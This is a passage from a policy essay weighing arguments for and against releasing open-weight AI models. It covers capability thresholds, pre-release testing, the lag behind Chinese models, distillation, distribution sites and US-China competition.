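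The Manhattan Institute paper accepts that the released models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It says such models exist, but only within a narrow range. That range may well shrink, because each stronger Chinese release raises the standard an American model has to meet to compete, while the level at which a published model becomes dangerous stays roughly the same unless defences improve. If the best Chinese model is good at hacking, an American one that matches it will be too. An evaluator could still approve the American model because it adds little to what people can already download, but, as discussed earlier, this baseline rises with every release.

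AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* makes the usual objection to antitrust protection, that companies that jointly set a safety standard also influence when a competitor's model can go on sale. An evaluator that the companies neither choose nor pay would reduce this risk. Small open developers would also need some say in the standard, because they are the competitors it could shut out.

### Do thresholds keep open models behind?

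An AI Frontiers article argues that exempting cheap models creates a "regulatory cliff" close to the frontier. Developers of open models above the threshold may be held responsible for misuse and modifications with no clear way to comply, while closed developers keep control of their models. The article predicts that users and businesses will end up renting capable AI from a few large companies. It recommends openness by default, with restrictions only where good evidence shows a serious risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply.

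Developers slightly above the threshold do face a sharp increase in duties, and the legal risk after release does fall mainly on open developers. But these burdens are a weaker explanation for why the best open models trail the best closed ones. Developers of closed models have the same safety duties in Europe, and the leading closed laboratories have much more money and compute. Kimi K3 has probably crossed the EU threshold and still came close to the frontier.

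Some of the article's evidence is also out of date. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, which is now hard to maintain for hacking. CEPS reports that success rates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, and GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed models on similar tests.

Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks open models at the frontier are unsafe and can't be made safe, because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights. He expects open models to match Mythos's hacking ability within a year. He thinks the only safeguard for a sufficiently dangerous model is not to publish it. He also argues that no law can both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks, which seems right whatever one thinks of the risks.

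He concedes that a person who takes advanced AI seriously can still support open weights up to some level of capability, and that the level at which they become dangerous has turned out to be higher than he expected. This is a good reason to test models rather than set a numerical threshold far in advance, because a law based on his earlier expectations would have banned models that did little harm.

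As a compromise, Mowshowitz mentions giving outside researchers full access to a model's weights without posting the weights online. This would preserve much of the benefit for safety research, though copies could leak. It wouldn't help a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers.

The two sides are closer on testing than on anything else. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings and document the decision to publish. Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with the rest exempt. Both plans need a threshold to decide who gets tested, so neither fully removes the cliff. They disagree about how easily a bad result should stop a release. AI Frontiers treats restriction as a last resort, but Amodei worries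 that a capable enough model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, when a defence takes years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests not spending political effort on a ban now. Its author doubts that open weights can last, but expects governments to ban them quickly after a first, fairly small disaster. The post acknowledges the main danger, which is that AI could improve so fast that the first attack isn't small. Another weakness is that a later ban couldn't withdraw the model used in the attack, or any equally good open model already released.

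### If another country publishes the model

The possibility of a comparable model from abroad complicates both positions. CEPS observes that holding back a product works only if nobody else builds the same one. It also notes that the best closed model now leads the best open one by just 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

Restraint in one country therefore mostly delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on whose model is withheld. If a European developer withholds an open model weaker than Kimi K3, attackers lose nothing, because they can download K3. If an American laboratory withholds a model well ahead of every open one, attackers must wait until another developer catches up. Recent estimates of that lag range from about four to six months. This suggests applying the strictest release rules to the few developers whose weights would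 be the strongest in the world, and worrying less about those still catching up.

Software companies can repair many flaws in six months if they get early access to the model that finds them. CEPS treats the lag as time for defenders to act, but notes that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while smaller organisations had to wait. Six months would help much less against an engineered virus if Amodei is right that the defence takes years.

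The lag can also change. The Manhattan Institute cites a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. If that is even partly true, American labs could lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, and publishing their best weights would shorten it.

European law is hard to enforce against foreign developers. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, according to CEPS. People could still download the weights. CEPS therefore proposes putting duties on the sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. But CEPS acknowledges that the files also spread through mirrors and torrents, so these duties would mainly affect companies that want to stay within the law. Amodei similarly objects to banning American businesses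 from using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

Domestic restraint also does more harm as foreign supply grows. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Ordinary users could then end up with worse models. According to the Manhattan Institute, attackers in CAISI's 2025 tests could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American ones. OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A hospital is safer with gpt-oss, so a rule that discouraged its release would have done harm without depriving criminals of anything.

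Restricting closed models can also push foreign customers toward Chinese open-weight models. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, the order covered only non-US citizens, but Anthropic couldn't tell who was a citizen and suspended the model for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A European company that suddenly lost access has a good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep, and the strongest such models available are Chinese.

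Foreign supply would matter less if the main suppliers tightened their own rules. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both Washington and Beijing had signalled limits on open weights. But China's October draft would grant automatic licences for open-source work, and *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that both countries' AI plans call for developing open models. Neither government seems likely to stop competing in open models unless the other does too.

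Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. An agreement limited to that danger would need to cover only the few laboratories able to train a model that poses it. But the United States and China would each still have to let someone check their laboratories' tests, and neither has agreed to do so.
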